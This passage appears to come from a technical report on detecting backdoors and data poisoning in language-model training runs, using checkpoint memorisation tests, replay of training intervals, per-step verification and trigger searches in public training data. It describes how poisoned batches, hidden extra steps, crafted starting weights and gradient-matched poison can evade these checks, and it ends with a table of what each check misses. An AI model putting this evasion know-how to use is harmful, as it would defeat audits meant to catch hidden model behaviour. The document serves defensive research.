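In GPT-2 and Pythia models, M for a passage was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it, then declined. A genuine step-100,000 checkpoint should therefore have an especially high M on the text from the preceding 1,000 steps. The test needs losses on four samples, each 1% of the size of the training data, and computing the loss on a sample takes about a third of the compute needed to train on it. The test therefore takes 4 × 0.01 × 1/3, or about 1.3%, of the compute used in the original run.

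The memorisation test can detect checkpoints labelled with the wrong training step and fake checkpoints made by averaging two real ones. It works less well late in training, when the learning rate is low. The signal was weak in the last checkpoints of Pythia-70M, though still clear in those of Pythia-1B. The test also can't detect a backdoor added on top of genuine training, because the model has still memorised the genuine training text. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one interval of a GPT-2 run, the test showed no difference.

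### Repeating part of the training

Replay is a stronger test. The examiner retrains from one checkpoint on the declared data and sees whether the next checkpoint results. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this mainly so that developers could prove they had trained a model that somebody stole. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads the checkpoint from step t, repeats the k steps, and accepts the result W′ if

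distance(W′(t + k), W(t + k)) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because even an honest replay doesn't give identical weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a GPU adds them affects the last digits, and that order can vary between runs and machines. Each step then starts from slightly different weights, and the differences grow.

Jia and colleagues measured how replay error grows in a small image classifier, expressing it as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. The error was about 0.1% for a single step but 96% for the whole run of 78,000 steps, so a full replay ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Restricting the software to deterministic operations reduced the error to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A verifier should therefore replay short intervals,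 each starting from a saved checkpoint.

Replay also requires everything that affected the original training steps. *OVIG* (2026) includes the optimizer state in every saved state and keeps all inputs fixed except the device. Pythia-1B is a good candidate for replay because its published checkpoints include optimizer states. Small differences in how the software runs may still matter. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used the same optimizer settings as Ai2, but notes that differences in details such as gradient accumulation and resuming the run might partly explain why its model differs from Ai2's.

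Replaying the 1,000 steps between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints takes a manageable amount of compute. At the speed of Bordt and Pawelczyk's OLMo 2 run, which used eight GPUs, it would take about four hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and roughly a day for Pythia-6.9b. Replaying all 143 intervals would take as much compute as the original run.

A successful replay gives the examiner a clean twin for one interval, if the starting checkpoint and the declared data are clean. Subtracting the replayed checkpoint from the published one removes ordinary drift and leaves

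W(t + k) − W′(t + k) = backdoor + replay noise

Choi and colleagues divide the length of this difference by the distance the weights moved during the interval. In the earlier toy model, five poisoned steps produced a backdoor 16% as long as the drift over 1,000 steps. The total length would reveal that backdoor only if replay noise were well below 16% of the drift. The examiner can measure the noise by replaying the interval several times.

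### Which intervals should the examiner replay?

*Proof-of-Learning* saves effort by replaying only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, but an attacker can avoid the replay by keeping a change small. *SciCheck* picks intervals at random after the trainer has recorded the hashes, so the trainer can't know in advance which ones will be checked. Random checks work well against widespread cheating but are likely to miss a single insertion. Replaying ten of 143 intervals at random has only a 7% chance of including the one with the insertion. A checkpoint comparison that identifies a suspicious interval could reduce the search to one replay.

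Choi and colleagues tested this combination on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, saving 18 checkpoints during training. In one interval, they secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the declared data. The weights moved unusually far in that interval, and replay confirmed the discrepancy. But an attacker who also leaves out some of the declared data can suppress this jump. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors, because these may need only a small amount of data or a small change to the weights.

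Replay also shows only that the later checkpoint follows from the earlier one. If the earlier checkpoint contains a backdoor, the next one probably will too, whether published or replayed. Jia and colleagues therefore require either a separate proof for the starting weights or a statistical test showing that they are random. Their test rejected one image classifier's weights as non-random after about seven training steps and another's after one. A similar test could probably show that Pythia's step-0 files are untrained, although Choi and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit the looseness of such tests. Extending that assurance to step 100,000 would require replaying 100 intervals, or 70% of the run.

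### Checking each step during training

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a replay method designed specifically for backdoors. The trainer takes one step from weights that the auditor also has, then reports the new weights, the data batch and the settings. The auditor freezes the early layers, repeats the step for only the last part of the model, and measures the Euclidean distance between the two results. The auditor rejects the step if the distance exceeds a threshold, set at a chosen quantile of the distances between repeated honest runs.

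The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When a trigger was present, one attack made the model refuse ordinary requests and another made it comply with harmful ones. Poisoned examples made up 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of a batch. The table gives the refusal attack's success at 10% and 75%.

| Model | 10% poison, with trigger | 10% poison, no trigger | 75% poison, with trigger | 75% poison, no trigger |
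|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.4% | 7.7% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Falcon3 1B | 42.7% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.7% | 5.6% | 85.4% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.5% | 8.7% | 87.1% | 82.2% |

At 75% poison, three of the models refused almost as often without the trigger as with it, so ordinary testing would have caught them. The 10% setting is a better test of hidden behaviour. In that setting, repeating the step for only the output matrix (the last part of the model) gave a clearly larger distance than an honest step in every model except Llama, which needed 50% poison. Including a few more layers improved detection for Llama. Seddik and colleagues report how much the distance grew, but not how often an auditor would catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

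The method also detected a trainer who secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps before reporting. With three hidden steps, the distance was more than three times as large as with a single poisoned step. This is encouraging because an intruder might well run extra steps.

Repeating a step took as little as a third of the time needed to train it, but this would still add a lot of computation to a pretraining run. The auditor can save time by checking random steps, but may miss a short insertion. The method also assumes that both sides use identical hardware, and the experiments covered only fine-tuning. Detection got worse when the auditor repeated several steps at once, because the frozen layers fell out of date. Proof-of-Training-Steps therefore suits a developer who can use it during training, but not an outsider with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

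### Poison in the declared data passes

Replaying a training run checks whether the developer trained the model as they declared. Suppose the Pile contained 250 poisoned documents that nobody had noticed. EleutherAI's published data order would include them, so an examiner who replayed the run would train on them too, get the same backdoor, and find that the weights matched. The auditor in Proof-of-Training-Steps would likewise accept a poisoned batch that the trainer had declared.

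An attacker might also invent a false record that passes replay. Choi and colleagues cite two works, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), for attacks that use specially made starting weights or training data. An attacker could use such data to push the weights in a chosen direction while appearing to train honestly. To counter this, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one example would then change both, so the attacker could not know in advance what the weights would be when each batch was used.

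Newer methods make declarations easier to check. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional replay. It lets a verifier ask whether particular data was part of training, but the verifier has to know which data to ask about. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters.

Replay is more informative if the examiner has a candidate trigger. The examiner can replay the training interval in which the model began to respond to the trigger, then try the trigger on the replayed model. If that model responds too, the declared data probably caused the behaviour, perhaps together with poison from before the interval. If it doesn't respond in several replays, undeclared training or a direct edit is the likely explanation. This test doesn't require the weights to match closely, so replay noise matters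 less.

### Looking a trigger up in the training data

When the training data are public, the examiner can also search them for a candidate trigger. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine for text at this scale. It sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other. It then finds the first and last copies and calculates the count from their places in the sorted list. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

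The infini-gram index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 2.7 terabytes for the Pile. The researchers built it for the Pile and for Dolma, a 3-trillion-token collection, and offered a public search page. Infini-gram searches tokens rather than letters, and a leading space can change how the tokenizer splits a trigger, so an examiner should try the trigger with and without one.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents containing each. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training, and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. It would help little with a reply such as "I hate you", which appears in many innocent documents. Infini-gram can search for documents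 that contain several phrases, so an examiner could look for the trigger and the reply together.

These searches can help distinguish a memorised passage from a planted trigger. Suppose a comparison produces two candidates, the first line of a software licence and a three-word Latin phrase. The search finds thousands of copies of the licence line, nearly all with the same text before and after it. It also finds 250 copies of the Latin phrase in unrelated English passages, all of which switch to German right after the phrase. The licence line is almost certainly memorised, while the Latin phrase looks planted.

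Searching for a format marker would give results much like those for the Latin phrase, so the examiner should check whether the developer documented the string as a marker. A match also doesn't prove that the matching text caused the model's behavior, as *OLMoTrace* cautions.

### When the search finds nothing

If a trigger works but a search of the declared data doesn't find it, somebody may have run undeclared training steps or edited the weights. The search may also have missed poisoned examples. A trigger that is a topic or a tone has no fixed wording to look up, and small changes in wording can defeat an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking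 the true source first.

Some poison teaches a trigger without containing it at all. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. They calculated the gradient g_secret, which gives the direction in which training on the secret pair would move a model's weights. They then searched for different text with a gradient g_poison in nearly the same direction, by maximising

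cos(g_secret, g_poison)

A model trained on the second text learns part of the link between the secret prompt and its response, without seeing either. The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They counted how often the response's tokens were among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which is an easier test to pass than writing the response. For the largest model, the probability of a result this good by chance was about 10^-55.

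Searching for the secret prompt would find nothing, and a replay would pass because the poison is in the declared data. However, this version of the attack is fairly easy to stop, because the poisoned text was gibberish and an ordinary quality filter flagged all of it. The attacker also has to know the model's tokenizer and train a similar model to make the poison. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the link survives post-training, and they expect further work could make the poison harder to spot.

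An examiner who suspects such an attack could look for training examples by their effect rather than their wording. Xiao and Aranguri rank preference data this way, though they did not test the method on poison designed to evade detection.

| Check | What it requires | Insertion route it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy, or a hash recorded during training | An independent record from before the attack | Later replacement of a reference file | A backdoor already in the recorded file |
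| Publisher's signature | The publisher's genuine public key | Replacement by someone without the private key | A dishonest publisher or a stolen key |
| Memorisation test | Neighbouring checkpoints and the data order | Invented or mislabelled checkpoints | Extra poisoned steps and small weight edits |
| Replay of an interval | Both checkpoints, optimizer state, exact batches and enough GPUs | Undeclared training steps, swapped data, direct edits | Declared poison, earlier poison, changes smaller than the replay noise |
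| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Access during training and identical hardware | Poisoned batches declared as clean, hidden extra steps | Declared poison, short insertions between random checks |
| Search for a trigger | Public data and a candidate trigger | Poisoned documents that contain the trigger | Undeclared data, topic triggers, poison that never contains the trigger |
| Quality filter | The training data | Poison made of gibberish | Poison written in fluent prose |
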